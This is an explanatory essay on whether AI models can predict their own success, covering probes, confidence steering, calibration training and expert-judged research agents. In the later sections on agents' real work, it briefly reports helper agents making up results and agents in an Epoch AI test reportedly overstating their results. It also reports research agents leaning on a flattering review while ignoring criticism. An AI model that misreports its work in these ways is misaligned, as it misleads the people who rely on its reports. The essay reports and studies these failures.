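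### Reading a model before it answers

A model may contain information about its chance of answering correctly that doesn't appear in its output. As a language model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and researchers can fit a simple formula, called a probe, that predicts something from those numbers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. They took the numbers from after the last word of the question, before the model began to answer.

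Their probe is unusually simple. They averaged the activity on questions the model went on to answer correctly, and subtracted the average for questions it got wrong. The result, *w*, is a direction in the space of possible activity. The score for a new question is how far its activity *h* lies along that direction from the midpoint *m* between the two averages:

score = (*h* − *m*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

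The researchers fitted this probe to six models with trivia questions and then tried it on other subjects. For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence, and they trained separate programs to predict its success from the text of the question alone. On new trivia questions, one of these programs did slightly better than the probe. On other subjects, the probe usually did much better than any of the alternatives:

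| Subject | Probe's gain in AUROC over the best alternative |
|---|---|
| Simple sums | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | None, as every method predicted poorly |

A program given only the text can learn which trivia topics a model is bad at, but this helps little with questions about birth years. The probe seems to detect something more general, perhaps whether the question has triggered a memory. Some of the models answered "I don't know" unprompted, and they tended to do so on questions with low scores.

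Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe the probe's failure on GSM8K as a failure to generalise to arithmetic reasoning. The probe worked on simple sums, so the difficulty is probably the reasoning rather than the arithmetic. Success on a word problem depends on several steps that the model hasn't yet taken when the probe reads its activity. Repairing a bug also depends on such steps, so good results on trivia are weak evidence that a probe could predict whether a repair will succeed.

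The probe's advantage over the question text also doesn't show that the information is specific to the model, because another model's internal activity might have worked equally well. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size, predicting each model's results from its own activity and from the others' activity on the same questions. A model's own activity gave no advantage on mathematics, and no clear advantage on factual questions for two of the three models.

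Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference. On about 80% of the factual questions, any two models were either both right or both wrong. A probe that perfectly predicted one model's results would therefore also predict 80% of the other's, without containing any information specific to that other model. So they looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual ones, each model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's in predicting its results, but on mathematics there was still no advantage.

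The 5% overstates the advantage a model's own probe would have on an ordinary mix of questions, because when two models get opposite results, anything the outside probe has picked up about the second model's success misleads it about the first. But in every pair of models, each model's own probe did better than the outside one, which is hard to explain unless models contain some information about their own factual knowledge that other models lack. Ashuach and colleagues attribute the advantage to each model's retrieval of its own memories. This is the best evidence so far that a prediction of correctness can draw on more than the difficulty of the question, although the effect is small and limited to recalling facts.

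### Raising and lowering confidence

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether models act on their internal confidence, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind altered it in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They began with 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, and measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer.

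GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its earlier confidence was the best predictor of which ones. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor in a statistical model that also included the question's difficulty, its wording and how easily a search could find relevant information. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to decline when its confidence was about 77%.

To test whether a model's confidence affects how often it declines to answer, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity they could change. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with confidence and 25 without, and calculated the difference in average activity between the two groups. Adding this difference to Gemma's activity on new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident. Gemma normally declined 28.2% of the new questions.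 At the strongest settings, adding the difference reduced this to 7.0%, and subtracting it increased it to 66.5%.

The Gemma result is less clear than it looks because the researchers chose the confident questions by ranking questions on the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining. The difference they added therefore partly represents an inclination not to decline, and adding it made Gemma decline less, as expected. The GPT-4o result doesn't have this problem because the researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence before giving it the option to decline.

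Acting on confidence also isn't the same as knowing one's limits. When GPT-4o had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right. When it could decline, 69.1% of the answers it gave were right, a small improvement for giving up more than half the questions. It must have declined at least 203 questions that it had previously answered correctly. Declining raised its overall score only if an error costs more than about one and a half times what a correct answer earns. (The prompt had encouraged caution by warning, falsely, that some questions might have no correct answer.)

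In the last part of the study, the prompt stated how confident a model should be before answering. As this threshold rose, GPT-4o declined more often and got more of its remaining answers right, as a model with useful information about its limits should. But it didn't apply the number literally, since when its confidence was 80%, it declined about half the time even at a stated threshold of 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instructions, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that worked best. A company that writes "decline if you are less than 90% sure" may therefore find that the model applies a quite different threshold.

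Kumaran and colleagues found no sign that Gemma had privileged access to whether its answers were correct. Its internal activity just before it answered predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, similar to the 0.62 for the probabilities it assigned to its answers. The researchers didn't let the models reason before answering, so models that check their own work might behave differently.

### Training models to report their chances

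If a model contains information about its chances of being right but reports it badly, training might improve its reports. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, tried such training on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model each training question several times and counted how often it gave its most common answer. They used past results to convert this consistency into a probability of being right, and trained the model to state that probability alongside its answer.

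For GPT-4.1-mini, the AUROC on new GSM8K problems rose from 0.53 to 0.76, and the calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Training on a mixture of subjects also raised the AUROC on medical questions, which weren't in the mixture, but only from 0.71 to 0.75. The models' accuracy hardly changed, so greater ability can't explain these gains.

The improvement depended on the form of the question. Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on either this task or stating probabilities didn't make a model better at the other. If training had given the models a general awareness of what they know, it should have helped with both. Training on both tasks together worked better, raising the AUROC on the medical questions to 0.79.

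Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what this kind of training teaches. They trained ten fairly small models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would assign to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to this probability (a correlation of 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that the training hadn't covered. (Part of the gain may come from reading the trained models' confidence with a probe instead of asking for it.)

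Although the researchers had trained the models to predict accuracy, the predictions often followed consistency more closely. Yax and colleagues define consistency by how concentrated a model's probabilities are on a few of the *M* options:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

*H* is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if every option is equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

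After Qwen3.5-9B trained on medical questions, its predictions for new medical topics correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. After it trained on arithmetic, its predictions for new arithmetic problems correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The new arithmetic problems closely resembled the ones in training, but the new medical topics, such as ophthalmology, did not. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency on questions about science or medicine. Across all the datasets, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely the prediction followed consistency.

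Yax and colleagues compare the accurate predictions on questions near the training data to knowledge of another person. A model can learn from its results in training that it is good at one kind of sum and bad at another, as an outside observer could. Consistency is a property of the model's own response to the current question. In these experiments, the most accurate predictions came from something like a track record, while consistency was a less accurate signal but worked on unfamiliar questions.

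### Errors made with confidence

Consistency is a useful guide because a competent model that keeps giving the same answer is usually right. But it doesn't measure whether the answer is true. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its chance of answering correctly is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong, but its consistency is about 0.88 in both cases.

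The medical predictions in the study by Yax and colleagues show this weakness. Qwen3.5-9B predicted high success on many questions that it almost always got wrong. It never predicted a success rate below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its actual rate was lower on many questions where it kept choosing the same wrong option.

Checking for consistency across samples can reveal failures that come and go, but more sampling doesn't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. If an agent has learned an outdated version of a code library, for example, it may call the same deleted function on each of ten attempts. Ashuach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's internal activity may not reveal such mistakes either, because it looked the same when models recalled a false fact as when they recalled a true one. Training text contains both false and true claims, and a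 model can learn both equally firmly.

### Agents that learn to foresee failure

Most of these experiments used single questions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to state its chance of completing a task at every step. The tasks came from three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores described in text), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (an online shop).

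The reward for each estimate is one minus its squared error, as in the Brier score, so on average the agent earns most by stating its true chance of success.

In the first experiment, the agent learned from recorded attempts. The table gives the AUROC of its estimates on other recordings, and of a forecast based only on the step number and the length of the agent's output:

| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
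|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's estimates before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Agent's estimates after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained estimates, after removing the effect of both | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

In two of the three environments, the forecast from step number and output length beat the trained agent's estimates. Failed attempts presumably tend to run longer, so an agent still working after many steps will probably fail. The last row shows that the trained agent's estimates also contained other information, especially in WebShop.

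Hathidara then trained the agent while it worked, and compared several attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, the agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success at the tasks. From its first step, the trained agent could partly recognise which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, although it showed early signs of this ability in TextWorld.

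An agent with this skill could usefully hand over difficult tasks at the start, but it would judge poorly whether a particular attempt had gone wrong. The skill may also be knowledge of which tasks are hard in general. A comparison with a second model, like that of Binder and colleagues, could test this.

An agent can also use its past results to predict its success, without any training. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a method that stores a model's graded tasks with its stated confidence and its reflections on how each went. The model consults this record when it estimates its chances on a new task, and the estimates improve as the record grows. Another model could read the same record, so a good estimate wouldn't be evidence of privileged access.

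### Forecasts from outside the agent

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes a Salesforce program that uses the record of an agent's steps to predict whether the agent has succeeded. Like the assessors that forecast success from ratings of a task, the program needs no estimate from the agent. It calculates 48 features from the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to each word or part of a word as it wrote. These features include how uncertain the first step was, how much confidence varied within a step, whether confidence rose or fell over time, and how many steps the agent took.

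The program multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. It learns the weights from earlier attempts whose outcomes are known. Zhang and colleagues chose this simple design because records of agents' work are expensive to collect. In tests with 100 to 400 attempts, it was more accurate and much more stable than more complicated programs.

This table compares the agent's own stated confidence with the version of the program that keeps only the most useful features:

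| Test | Calibration error, agent | Calibration error, program | AUROC, agent | AUROC, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard questions from many fields) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The improvement in calibration is large, but part of it comes from learning how often the agent succeeds. On HLE, the program was hardly better than the agent at distinguishing successes from failures. On GPQA, its AUROC of 0.706 is about equal to that of the imaginary agent with 100 job offers, which made a profit once it had the right cut-off.

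A company could use such a program to send any work with a predicted chance of success below 80% to a human reviewer. The system as a whole would be safer because fewer bad results would get through, even if the agent knew no more about its limits than before and still claimed to be 95% sure of everything. For this purpose, the company doesn't need to settle whether the agent has privileged access to anything.

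The program needs the probabilities behind the agent's words, which many commercial models don't provide. In these tests it assessed completed attempts, so it could help a company decide whether to accept a patch but not whether to assign the job. And because it relies mainly on signs of uncertainty, it is likely to miss some of the errors the agent makes confidently. For example, an agent that has learned an outdated function may use it without showing uncertainty, leaving a record much like that of a successful repair, even though running the code would expose the mistake immediately.

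## What AI systems' real work shows

Unlike a test, much paid work has no definition of success set in advance. The goal may be vague, the job may last for days, and the person who receives the result may not check it. Evidence about how AI agents handle such work comes from a few long experiments judged by experts, and from companies' records of how their own staff use agents.

### Six days on an open question

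In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers by other researchers, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't have learned the findings in training or looked them up, and people who had spent months on each question could judge the agents' results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation".

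The usual judges of AI-written research are less dependable. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, warns that superficial novelty can fool a language model judge. Conference reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those accepted.

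Some AI models make predictions from tables of data, such as patients' records, and become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. One of the two questions was how to build an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but stays quiet when the data have changed harmlessly. The other was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights.

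Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days. It had $3,000 of credit for its running costs, more credit for experiments, a computer and access to the web. It read the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced a complete paper each time. It didn't get stuck in a loop of technical errors, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted it would.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent working on the alarm gave up all six of its approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist.

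Claude Opus 4.7, the previous version, had usually matched or beaten professionals on GDPval. But GDPval's tasks specify what to deliver, whereas here the agent had to decide what evidence would answer the question. The task's length alone doesn't explain the failure, since an earlier model in a similar scaffold had built and released an iPhone app by itself.

### Criticism the agents didn't use

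Each agent could send its draft to a reviewer, a second agent that saw only the paper and a NeurIPS review form. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults the human experts later found. One expert called the alarm paper's conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The reviewer had already written in its final review that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage".

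The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither abandoned its approach to start again. Both gave too much weight to an outside review tool that had rated early drafts more favorably, and cited its assessment in their final reports.

This is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than it seems, although it resembles the behaviour of agents that notice a task is blocked and carry on anyway. The reviewer was judging a text, not predicting what the agent could do. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate. The instructions required a paper, with no option to abstain, so the experiment can't show whether either agent would have returned the question unanswered.

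The agents' use of time and money is more revealing. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It used just over a third of its credit, and the alarm agent used about 40%, although both could check their balances at any time. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again.

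Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, and the agent made the opposite mistake. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper.

An agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but these agents planned as if they couldn't. The reason may be that models learn from text about how long work takes people. They would then be describing people's abilities instead of their own, much as Variengien suggests they do with text about older models.

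### How much two papers can show

Two failures in two attempts rule out only success rates above about 78%, at 95% confidence. The logs are more informative than the count because they show how the agents failed. Similar failures also occurred with a second model and scaffold.

The reviewers weren't neutral, because they knew an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The core research team, whose members chose the papers and interpreted the logs, is also known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence. The team released the reviews and its prior predictions so that others could check its interpretation. Its coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on an early conclusion.

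Still, bias can't explain everything. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have got them rejected without review, and the agents' own reviewer also gave them poor reviews. The median collaborator had estimated a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept", so the team hadn't considered failure certain.

The result may not hold for stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use Anthropic's best model at the time, because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in AI research. The result may also not extend to research with a clear measure of success. Hugging Face gave an agent 11,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to find the best mixture of training data for a small model that handles images and text, while keeping the model, training code and tests fixed. The agent's mixture raised the average test score from 58.8% to 62.8% and beat the best mixture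 that the company's researchers had found in more than 200,000 hours of computing.

In that project, every experiment returned a number that showed whether the last idea had helped. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the core team, predicts fast progress on problems of this kind. The two results suggest that current agents are good at improving a score but poor at deciding which score is worth improving, though three projects are little evidence for that.

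### Reports that nobody checks

A person who delegates several days of work usually reads the report rather than the logs. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers more attractive. In five cases, a helper agent made up or misrepresented a result, but the main agent caught it each time. The main agent had been told to double-check its helpers, so these cases don't show whether it would have checked without being told.

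Other agents have been less careful. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI, the institute behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, tested whether agents could reproduce training methods they hadn't seen, and the agents' write-ups reportedly overstated their results. An overstated report is worse than an unfinished job if someone builds on the reported results. It also distorts any record of success based on agents' own reports.

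### OpenAI's records of its own research

Companies can observe far more work than any experiment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes what happened to the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents. A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports large improvements between March and October:

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
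|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depended as much on the kind of work as on its length. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds figures for broader categories, including 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

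A manager could use these rates to decide what to delegate without asking the agent anything. If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, monitoring is worth delegating but writing that code isn't. However, the rates apply only to the kinds of tasks researchers chose to hand over, and those choices change. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the improvement.

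Suppose that an agent always completes 80% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, and that researchers give it 100 tasks a month:

| | First month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 20 | 60 |
| Difficult tasks | 80 | 40 |
| Successes | 32 | 56 |

The success rate rises from 32% to 56% although the agent hasn't improved. Conversely, if researchers come to trust an agent and give it harder work, its success rate may stay level even though the agent has become much better.

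Human help makes the success rates harder to interpret. In OpenAI's September figures, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These figures are useful evidence of what the agent and the researcher can do together, but they don't show what would have happened without the researcher's help.

OpenAI also used an AI system to decide whether each task had succeeded, and estimated difficulty by how long a person would take. An automated grader can be badly wrong about new models, as the grader for freelance projects was. OpenAI's September figures leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If a fifth of all tasks were uncertain and 46% of the rest succeeded, the success rate across all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The uncertain cases probably include some failures that nobody has noticed yet, which are the failures an owner most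 needs to know about.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. In one survey, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep them for three months. In another, Infobae reports, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. An agent can be this valuable and still fail at more than half of the longer tasks, provided its users can spot the failures with little effort. Some researchers also complained of poor research judgement and low-quality output that needed close review, as did the experts in the shadow evaluations.

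### Nine minutes or several hours

Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that records of AI systems' real work contradict the best-known benchmark trend. METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% time horizon of about four hours, meaning it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people that long. Using the companies' data, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

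Naam compares these horizons with what benchmarks would predict for recent models, using a rule of thumb that five more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the 80% horizon. The predicted horizons are roughly six hours for Google, which is 41 times too high, and nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times too high. He also says OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implies.

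Part of these gaps may come from how METR defines a task's length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, uses the time a task takes someone who knows the field but not the particular project. Naam cites an estimate that insiders are up to ten times faster, so a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might count as 160 minutes on METR's scale. If the companies' estimates assume an insider, a full tenfold correction would shrink the gaps to about fourfold and threefold. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, had already warned that benchmark times might differ from real ones.

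Tasks that nobody could complete widen the gap further. Benchmark designers try to remove these, but a researcher may ask an agent for something impossible or too vague to do. If 15% of requests are like this, the agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR's fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of 27 minutes at 80% success, but only about two and a half minutes at 94%. If 20% or more of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent has no meaningful 80% horizon. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and says the uncertainty doesn't much change his conclusions, but an 80% horizon is very sensitive to the size of the correction.

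His point about slow growth is harder to answer. If insiders are always ten times faster, that affects June and October equally, so it doesn't change the growth rate. But growth would look slower than it was if researchers had begun to delegate harder tasks of the same length. To check whether growth really was slow, OpenAI would have to give its newer agents some of the tasks it delegated in June.

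Differences in marking may also contribute. Most benchmarks count a patch as a success if it passes the tests, even if the project's maintainers wouldn't accept it, which would make it a failure at work. To compare these standards, METR (2025) judged agents' patches for 18 issues from two large software projects, both with the original developers' tests and by hand.

The low figures are more relevant to a company deciding what to delegate, because they reflect the vague requests and broken tools that its own staff would meet. They don't show that the benchmarks measure ability wrongly, because an agent may be able to do a four-hour task under good conditions and still be unreliable on 20-minute tasks in an ordinary office.

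### What a better record would contain

Companies choose which records to publish. According to Naam, Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from a report on the company's internal data. METR (2026) warns that accounts of AI's contributions to research tend to favour successes, which makes them hard to generalise from. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing unflattering figures, but outsiders can't check how it classified the tasks.

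The figures also contain no forecasts by the agents, so they can't show whether the agents knew which tasks they would fail. A company could collect forecasts with little effort by having the agent and the person delegating each task record a chance of success beforehand. Someone other than the agent would later record the outcome and any human help. The company would also give the agent a small random sample of the tasks that people had kept for themselves, limited to those where failure would do little harm. Without that sample, the record would cover only work that someone already expected the agent to manage, and an agent that was very bad at everything else could look like a good judge of its limits.
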